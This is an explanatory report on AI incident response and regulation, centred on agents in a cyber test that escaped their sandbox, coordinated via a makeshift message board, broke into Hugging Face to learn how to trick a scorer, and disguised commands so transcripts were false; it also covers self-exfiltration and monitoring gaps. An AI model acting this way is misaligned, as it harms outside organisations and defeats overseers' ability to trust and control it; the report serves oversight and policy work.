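Developers' published frameworks cover preventing theft in more detail than what happens after it. Stelling and colleagues quote one in which the developer promises to make it "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers, and eventually states, to steal the weights. They gave it a score of zero on whether it sets a measurable target for this. The passage describes access controls and secure storage, which don't help once a copy has leaked. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers promise to protect their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

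Anthropic's recommended standard for the most dangerous biological models covers the harm a thief could do with stolen weights, but it doesn't include steps to take on the day of a theft.

In an agenda published in July 2026, Gekker and colleagues conclude that existing plans for responding to security incidents do not fit the particular risks of frontier AI. Companies know how to handle a leak of customer data, but the usual frameworks largely don't cover model theft, and there is no clear way to detect it, find out who did it or repair the damage. Responses so far have been fragmented and sometimes improvised.

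Gekker and colleagues want playbooks, written instructions for a particular kind of incident, with separate versions for developers, companies that build products on their models, and regulators. Each would specify who has the authority to take disruptive steps, such as disconnecting servers or switching off a service, and when to bring in others. The companies that use a model need a playbook as much as its developer does, because a service they depend on may disappear without notice. Gekker and colleagues also want software that can spot tampering with a model and isolate servers automatically. They note that many groups are already working on parts of this, so anyone starting a new project should first find out what exists.

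They recommend testing the playbooks in exercises before many companies adopt them. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident, such as a theft of weights, one decision at a time. Outside partners can join, which matters because much of the response to a leak depends on software makers, hosts, cloud companies and officials.

The experts in their survey ranked this work third for cost-effectiveness, although it did not make the top ten for importance. The scores came from a workshop of 14 people, and seven more people judged how hard each project would be, so the exact ranks mean little. Still, the combination makes sense, because a playbook prevents far less harm than keeping the weights safe but costs very little by comparison. A tabletop exercise takes an afternoon and can reveal, for example, that nobody on the night shift has permission to disconnect a server.

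## What is the plan if a model escapes its developer's control by itself?

A developer needs someone with permission to disconnect servers even if no thief is involved, because its own AI agents may be the intruders. People use "escape" for several different events, and the right response depends on which one has happened.

In the mildest case, an agent acts outside its test environment while the model still runs on the developer's machines. This happened at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026. If someone notices, the developer can end the incident by stopping the model, but may also have to clean up programs and stolen passwords that the agent left on other computers.

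A model might also copy its weights to outside computers (self-exfiltration), and that copy would keep running even if the developer switched off its own servers. None of the three companies has reported self-exfiltration in the incidents described here, and Anthropic explicitly stated that Claude had not done it.

A system that nobody can shut down would be even more serious. It might run in too many places for anyone to find every copy, or people might depend on it so heavily that they could not agree to switch it off. No known incident has gone this far. But an agent that has broken into outside servers, as OpenAI's did in July, has somewhere to send a copy of itself. It would still have to access its own weights and find enough chips to run them.

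### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In May 2026 OpenAI was training new research models, and some tasks needed files from the internet that the agents could not reach. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they began leaving notes for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages. By late May an internal team had seen an agent use this improvised message board and agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in early July the leaders of the company's security response still did not know how significant the board was.

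On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff on call traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden code. They advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents used the package service so heavily that it went down. Responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over the service, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

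The next day agents used another unknown flaw in the service to reach the internet, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face with the help of passwords that its users had accidentally exposed. Most of the break-in happened over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data.

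Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses language models to pick out real threats from routine security alerts. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to the police. When it told the public on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

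Meanwhile, agents had also attacked OpenAI's own network. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster, and an alert about unusual use of credentials finally led to a full investigation. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, though California's AI law did not require the company to report it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

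By then, 13 days had passed since the agents regained internet access, and 24 since the alert, after which on-call staff had let the test continue. OpenAI had shut down the main model's family and locked away its weights by 23 July. On 29 July it found another snapshot from that family still in use, which suggests that it lacked a complete list of copies.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the period up to 13 July.

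Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours the agents found a way to work out the hidden codes without breaking into anything. But they had read a public paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would reject a code obtained by cheating. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

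OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include such a check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. They could have submitted the codes they already had.

OpenAI puts more weight on agents searching for solutions online, though it describes the same mistake about the scorer. If agents were mainly looking for answers, developers could help prevent such incidents by hiding the answers better. If METR is right, that would have done little good, and developers would do better to remove impossible tasks and reward agents for reporting that they are stuck.

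The agents also influenced each other. Many wrote in their chain of thought that the attack was outside their task, then joined it anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. One agent held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused, and a few took destructive steps to block the transfer of private data, but there were too few of them to stop the rest.

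The most worrying finding for anyone planning a response may be that records of what an agent did can be false. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The cases were small and easy to spot, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the scorer, not people. OpenAI says the tampering it saw never affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. But METR found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given it, and could not rule out having missed subtler cases. A developer should therefore keep records of what its agents do where the agents cannot reach them.

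METR's work doesn't settle how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, and the agreed questions didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or the later attack on its network. The evidence about missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself, though it had little to gain by inventing them.

### Stopping agents sooner

OpenAI already had programs that read its models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It now requires them whenever models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools during reinforcement learning or testing. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors after it knew what to look for, and the next incident may look different.

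The new rules on who must act seem more important. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. For these alerts, the rule reverses the default of 27 June, when the staff on call needed a reason to stop the test.

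On 11 July the agents took 29 minutes from uploading a malicious file to Hugging Face to sharing the first stolen production passwords on the message board. A pause after an hour would have been too late to prevent that, but it would have prevented most of the 13-hour spread through Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test if nobody answers the alert, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

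OpenAI is also deciding in advance who can pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Its chief strategy officer told the Australian parliament that, after a breach of Australia's Medicare system, the company added monitoring that lets staff intervene immediately if a model in training reaches the internet in a way it shouldn't (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Some remedies take little effort. When OpenAI gave its models the same instructions and surrounding software as the version its customers use, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. The company had left these out to measure the models' full ability. Testers can switch off the safeguards that stop a model from hacking and still tell it clearly which systems it may attack.

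### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found, in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. The tests came from the security company Irregular, and a misunderstanding had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

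The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise, and published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. An internal research model stopped by itself, but only after it had broken into a company's application. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign about newer models but warns against concluding much from three cases.

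Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed either. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that the company later searched 481 million transcripts and its count of incidents rose to four. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company also briefly paused some training.

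In early August Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service during testing. Meta also blamed a configuration mistake by Irregular, CTV News reported.

At Anthropic and Meta, the models had internet access by accident, and a careful check before the tests would probably have prevented the problem. OpenAI's agents found a way through a barrier that the company had tested. All these cases had the same weakness in monitoring. The security expert Katie Moussouris told Fortune (2026) that the companies were not watching their models in real time, and that she was taken aback by how long they took to detect the behaviour.

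### Plans for something worse

A developer can stop a single test. Several researchers, most of them since 2025, have begun to plan for cases where that would not be enough.

The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) focuses on preparing organisations and getting governments and developers to work together. It also recommends stronger protection for weights and algorithmic techniques, which would make both theft and self-exfiltration harder. In another 2025 RAND paper, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that planning is urgent and outline the institutions it would need.

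*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as a matter of degree and offers policymakers practical tools to prepare for it. This is useful because officials who wait for an obvious takeover may miss smaller warnings. The July incident is one example, and no plan for an unstoppable AI would have covered it.

Michael Vermeer of RAND examined the extreme case of a hostile AI that has already spread around the world. He considered three options: using other AI systems against it, shutting down the internet, and setting off nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics. Vermeer thinks the world is unprepared for such a case, according to 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan*.

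None of Vermeer's options is attractive. Completely shutting down the global internet would be particularly difficult. An AI built to hunt another would probably need as much freedom as its target, so it could become a second AI to worry about. Vermeer also suggests simpler programs that would multiply and use up the computing resources a rogue AI needs, but he is unsure that they could compete with it.

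### Escalation and circuit breakers

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the most systematic plan. It covers only incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and it separates adversarial from accidental incidents because they need different responses.

In an adversarial incident, an AI system deliberately works against human control. Because the system may adapt to each countermeasure, Gruetzemacher recommends that officials start with limited steps and move to harsher ones if those fail, with higher authorities approving each escalation. Officials should keep each measure in place until they have checked that the threat is gone.

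An accidental incident has no such opponent. For example, many AI systems might react to each other faster than people can follow, draining money or electricity. For such incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic mechanisms that cut a connection when activity passes a set limit. Stock exchanges halt trading this way when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected.

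Both kinds of response have three classes, according to how much disruption the incident justifies.

| Class | How far the response goes | Adversarial: escalation | Accidental: circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems; using other AI systems as a countermeasure | Automatic off switches; sandboxes; points at which a person must approve |
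| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Splitting or shutting down networks; cutting off computing power; an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; splitting national networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns across several countries; cutting infrastructure links between them |

Gruetzemacher thinks countries could introduce circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, since they resemble safety devices already in use. Preparing to escalate is harder because it needs approval at the national security level. Circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, where a false alarm could itself be catastrophic.

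In either kind of incident, containment comes first, then neutralisation. Containment cuts off what the AI needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Neutralisation removes the AI, or whatever set off the incident, before anyone restores those services. If officials skip neutralisation, the danger returns when they switch the power back on. An adversarial system might prepare for a shutdown by hiding dormant copies.

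### Would these plans have helped in July?

The July incident was not loss of control by Gruetzemacher's definition, because OpenAI could stop its models once it understood what was happening. All the measures that would have helped belong to Class 0. The table, written with hindsight, shows who could have ordered each one.

| Measure | When it could have helped | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|
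| Stop the test | 27 June, after the security alert | OpenAI's staff on call, who advised against it |
| Lock away the model's weights | 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken over the package service | OpenAI, which did so by 23 July |
| Keep the tests off until staff understood the message board | 7 July, when the tests resumed | OpenAI, which is now defining who approves a restart |
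| Close off the affected servers and replace passwords | 11 July, when the break-in began | Hugging Face |

Hugging Face could defend its own servers, but it could not stop agents running on OpenAI's. It couldn't ask OpenAI to stop them either, because it did not know where they came from. A shared emergency contact list would not have solved this by itself. Developers also need a way to check quickly whether a reported attack came from their own machines. OpenAI linked the attack to its own machines only after it had found the stolen passwords.

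The incident supports Gruetzemacher's rule about neutralisation. OpenAI took the package service offline on 5 July, fixed the flaw it knew about and resumed testing two days later. Agents were back on the internet within a day, because OpenAI was still using the same research model, which had learned in training to use such message boards, and still giving it impossible tasks. On 19 July, agents from a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights. This could have happened without any agent planning for later ones, and a thorough clean-up would have removed the material.

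It is less clear whether this incident was adversarial or accidental. The agents deliberately got round barriers and found new routes when OpenAI closed old ones. But they were trying to pass a test, and much of the danger came from unplanned cooperation among agents that should have been kept apart. Gruetzemacher accepts that the categories can overlap. A developer should probably begin with a circuit breaker, because it can stop the activity before anyone knows the motive, and then plan the restart as if facing an opponent.

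Gruetzemacher leaves detecting and verifying an incident out of the framework, and these were the hardest parts in July. OpenAI could have switched off its agents from the first day, but it didn't correctly understand what they were doing. A plan that starts when everyone agrees there is an emergency would have started on 19 or 20 July, after Hugging Face had dealt with the break-in alone.

Authority would also be much less clear in a Class 1 incident. The Future Society, which works on AI emergency planning, notes that no US federal plan covers what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. A bill introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a powerful model, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Such an order would help only while the developer still controlled every copy.

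### If a model copies itself

When a model copies itself out of its developer's control, known as self-exfiltration, the developer faces both a leak and an uncooperative model. The steps for a leak still apply, such as stopping the transfer, working out which version got out and warning the people most exposed. But unlike a stolen file, which does nothing until someone runs it, a model that has copied itself might already be looking for more computers.

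Gruetzemacher describes a short window after such an escape when a capable model is independent but still relies on a few identifiable machines. This is the best time to act. A very large model would have to rent or hijack a powerful server, which limits the number of places to search. Cloud companies could look for the model's file or for unexplained use of such servers, if the developer warned them within hours and they had agreed beforehand what to do. Once the model has backup copies with several companies and in several countries, each shutdown removes only one of them.

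A smaller model would be less capable but harder to find, because it could run on ordinary computers. Gruetzemacher warns that many copies spread across cloud servers and home devices could be difficult to eradicate, even if none is very sophisticated.

The developer should also stop the original. It may be helping the copy, and its records may show where the copy went. OpenAI's experience with the overlooked snapshot suggests that a developer can take more than a week to find every version of a model inside its own company.

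### When the response does more harm than the incident

Drastic measures could easily do more harm than the incident they are meant to stop. Gruetzemacher expects that a Class 2 shutdown would disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Even a broad network shutdown would hamper the responders, who use the same networks to share evidence and distribute patches. The network shutdown might also fail, since copies of the AI could survive on machines that stay connected.

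Officials would need to be very sure that the threat was real before a power shutdown could be expected to save lives overall. As a rough calculation, suppose that a shutdown would kill 40 million people, that the AI incident would otherwise kill 100 million, and that the shutdown has a 50% chance of preventing those 100 million deaths. If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, the shutdown prevents an expected *p* × 0.5 × 100 million deaths, which exceeds 40 million only if *p* is above 80%. Officials could hardly be that sure in the first days of an incident, since OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing.

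Gruetzemacher replies that countries can prepare by storing food, making the supply of medicines more robust and building backup power systems, so that fewer people die if the grid goes down. If preparation cut the deaths from a shutdown to 4 million, the threshold would fall from 80% to 8%, and leaders might then be willing to act in time. These preparations would also help after a solar storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so even people who think a rogue AI is unlikely have reason to consider them.

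Under the lower threshold, officials who act at 8% will be wrong more than nine times out of ten, and each mistaken shutdown would still kill 4 million people in this example. Resilience reduces the harm from a shutdown but does not improve the evidence for ordering one. If the threat were human extinction, the same calculation would justify acting on even weaker evidence, and the decision would depend almost entirely on how much officials trusted an estimate of a tiny probability.

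Other kinds of resilience aim to make a takeover harder. Gruetzemacher suggests physical off switches for energy systems that only people can operate, and hardware that blocks commands to autonomous machines unless the commands have valid cryptographic approval. These measures seem easier to justify than a plan to switch off the grid, because they do little harm if the threat never appears. Gruetzemacher adds that they might deter an AI from trying. This is more speculative because it assumes that the AI judges its chances accurately, but in July hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round a check that did not exist.

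## What do laws and official agreements already require?

OpenAI told the public about the July break-in voluntarily; California's AI law did not require it to report the incident. Most of the testing, security and planning described so far is also voluntary, but governments have begun to require parts of it. The main questions for each set of rules are whether developers must red-team their models, secure the weights, plan for a leak or an escape, and report one if it happens. As of early December 2026, the European Union has the most demanding rules on all of these, but it has not yet punished anyone for breaking them.

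### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These models roughly match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones and could cause widespread harm to public health, safety or society as a whole. Under Article 55, developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing (another name for red teaming), and reduce the risks they find. They must protect the models and the hardware that holds them with an adequate level of cybersecurity. They must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

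Article 55 does not define "adequate". The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) gives much of the detail. The Code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can show they comply with the Act by following it, while those that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral as signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Article 55 of the EU AI Act still applies to any of them that offers a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk in the EU.

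### Testing under the Code

The Code's rules on testing address several known weaknesses of red teaming. Testers must bring out at least as much of a model's ability as the people likely to misuse it could, and must try to prevent the model from hiding what it can do. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must also do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which few developers promised when Stelling and colleagues scored their frameworks in 2025. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, which should help evaluators who have had to rush, as METR did with o3.

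A signatory must also have independent outsiders test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is no more dangerous than one that has already gone through a full assessment. A leading developer's newest model will seldom qualify, because it usually scores higher than any earlier model. The second exception is for a company that looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Few organisations can test a leading model for biological or cyber risks, so companies may well use this exception.

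Samwald and colleagues define independent evaluators as people or organisations with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. This definition clearly excludes a subsidiary, but it is less clear whether it excludes a testing firm that earns a large part of its income from one developer.

A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. The company makes this judgment itself, as it does under its own framework, but must justify it in a report that the AI Office normally receives by the day of release. The company cannot redact the report unless national security law requires it to, and must include at least five random samples of the model's behaviour from each relevant test. Regulators can therefore see much more than the public does, but the company does not need their approval to release the model.

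### Security under the Code

Each signatory must set a security goal naming the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders, as well as outside attackers who don't work for a state. The Code describes the outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. These attackers are almost exactly RAND's class 3, which SL3 should usually stop. The Code counts AI models among possible insiders, so the defences must also guard against self-exfiltration.

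Measure 6.1, which contains this requirement, says that the goal must include "other expected threat actors", given what the company's models can do now and may do later. It does not mention states. The company initially decides which attackers it expects, and the Code sets no minimum level of protection against states, although the developer of a leading model could hardly argue that it expects no attack by one. If the Financial Times' report on OpenAI and Anthropic is right, both companies are close to the Code's minimum, or just below it.

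An appendix sets 25 security objectives, with measures for each. For comparison, RAND's SL3 standard has 262 controls, so the Code leaves developers much more to work out for themselves. Its main measures for the weights are:

- a register of every device and location that stores them
- strong encryption of stored copies, with the keys in a dedicated security chip
- confidential computing "as appropriate"
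- limits on how much data can leave through systems that have access to them
- a check at least every six months on which people and programs have access
- background checks on staff and contractors who could reach them
- sandboxes to keep a model from copying itself out

Companies must also test their own security by attacking it, and have a team that watches for intrusions and responds to them. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must explain the replacement to the AI Office.

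The Code exempts a model from the security rules if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. If open-weight models are about nine months behind closed ones, the rules would stop applying to a new closed model after roughly nine months. The exemption is mostly sensible, but a closed model can be weaker overall and still be better at something dangerous, and the Code doesn't explain how to compare two such models.

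The security rules also stop applying once the developer publishes the weights. The Code does not forbid publication, but the developer must first determine that the risks are acceptable, taking into account that people may fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards.

### Five days to report a theft

A signatory has five days to send the AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or self-exfiltration of model weights. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

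The Code defines exfiltration to include unauthorised access to weights in secure storage, even if the intruder copied nothing. The company also has to report a breach even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved.

A company might argue that the theft of a model is not a serious incident if it has no known victims. The AI Act defines serious incidents by their consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property, and under the Code, the Act's definitions take priority over the Code's own. This would be awkward for a signatory to argue, because the Code explicitly lists exfiltration.

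A bigger weakness is that the five days start only when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, but OpenAI's staff didn't connect them to the attack until 20 July. The deadline would therefore have been 25 July, two weeks after the attack began. Anthropic's five days would have started about three months after its earliest incident. Signatories must have ways of spotting incidents, but the Code sets no limit on how long detection can take, so a developer that monitors its models badly gets more time.

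The Code's requirements are also stronger on reporting than on planning. Companies must make particular managers responsible for responding to serious incidents, and must withdraw a model if necessary. The Code doesn't require a response plan for a leak, with a list of whom to warn or rules about who can disconnect a server at night.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The AI Office prefers to start with informal technical discussions, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a note from the American law firm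 Wilson Sonsini.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Many of the questions did not concern weights or red teaming. One set was about copyright and training data, and another covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). A company that gives a misleading answer can be fined, and if the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

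Its capacity to do so is limited. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, roughly one for each company that received a request in August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic quickly became the main test of the new powers. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *AI must remain under human direction*.

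The Office sent the two companies further questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that they had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

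In early December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, a spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months of questions is not slow for a new regulator, but it means nobody yet knows how the AI Office will interpret the most important rules.

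### Does the AI Act cover an escape during testing?

The companies' best legal defence may be that their agents escaped during tests. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Legal experts therefore doubt that the Act covers these incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

A Commission official replied that the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will lead to legal disputes. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

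The Commission's reading makes sense as policy, since a research exemption is meant to protect work that stays in the laboratory, but it is less certain as law. The Commission's case is stronger where the model was already on sale. KQED reported that OpenAI attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not yet released, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available. The Code's signatories also accepted that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act.

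Even if the Commission wins this argument, much of its information will come from the companies. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, including how much computing power a company has used and how its models performed in tests.

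### California: publish a plan and follow it

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a frontier safety framework. According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and identifies and responds to serious incidents.

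The law does not set a standard for any of this. A developer that accurately described mediocre security, and then provided it, would comply with that part of the law. SB 53 also does not require outside testing, though a company must disclose the extent of outsiders' involvement when it releases a new model. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement shortly before the final vote.

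SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer must not make false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework. It can weaken the framework, but must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

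California's AI safety law lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. The law gives the state no power to read the redacted parts, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, so the state may be unable to judge how well the weights are protected. The maximum fine is $1 million. The EU's limit is 3% of yearly sales, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales.

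### How thefts without injuries dropped out

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that a July 2025 draft of the bill would have counted any theft of model weights as such an incident. The final law defines the term much more narrowly.

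| Event | Reportable under the July 2025 draft | Reportable under the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them | Always | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Unless it happens in a test designed to bring out this behaviour | Same, but only if it also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
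| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Based on a threshold of more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Based on a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |

The condition about death or injury in the first row was added on 5 September 2025, a week before the Assembly passed the bill. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, had held discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and safety experts. When San Francisco Public Press asked who had made the individual changes and why, Wiener's office said it could not answer.

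There was a reasonable case for narrowing the draft, which covered any unauthorised access to weights and so could include an employee who opened a file without permission and did no harm. But the final wording is much narrower than it needed to be. It excludes theft by a foreign state that keeps its copy secret, which is probably the most serious kind. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told San Francisco Public Press that a theft of weights should be a "huge red flag" for the authorities, because the injuries come later.

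The narrow definition also weakens the law's emergency deadline. A developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft counts as a critical safety incident only after someone has been hurt. Until then, the deadline can apply only if a model deceives its developer.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

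Nobody died or was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so deception is the only part of the definition that could apply. The law's exclusion covers only deception, and only in tests designed to bring it out, while ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. That is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

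OpenAI would still have had a good argument that it didn't have to report the break-in as deception, because the agents that disguised their commands were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not OpenAI's staff. The state would also have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

The July 2025 draft might well have covered the break-in, because its definition included loss of control that damaged property, and Hugging Face had to rebuild some of its machines. Even if it had, the public might not have heard about the break-in, because reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, are exempt from the state's public records law, and will appear only as anonymous totals in a yearly summary that starts in 2027.

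### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed a stronger bill in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version it passed would have required companies to report the theft or escape of a model if the incident gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". This test is better than California's because it excludes trivial cases without requiring that someone be injured first. The bill would also have let state officials read most of what companies redacted from their safety plans.

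Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that lowered the fines and brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Because of the changes, the original bill's broad definition of an incident may not match what companies will have to report.

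### Voluntary agreements in Washington and Paris

No US federal law specifically requires AI developers to red-team their models, secure the weights or report a leak. The government can still intervene, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5.

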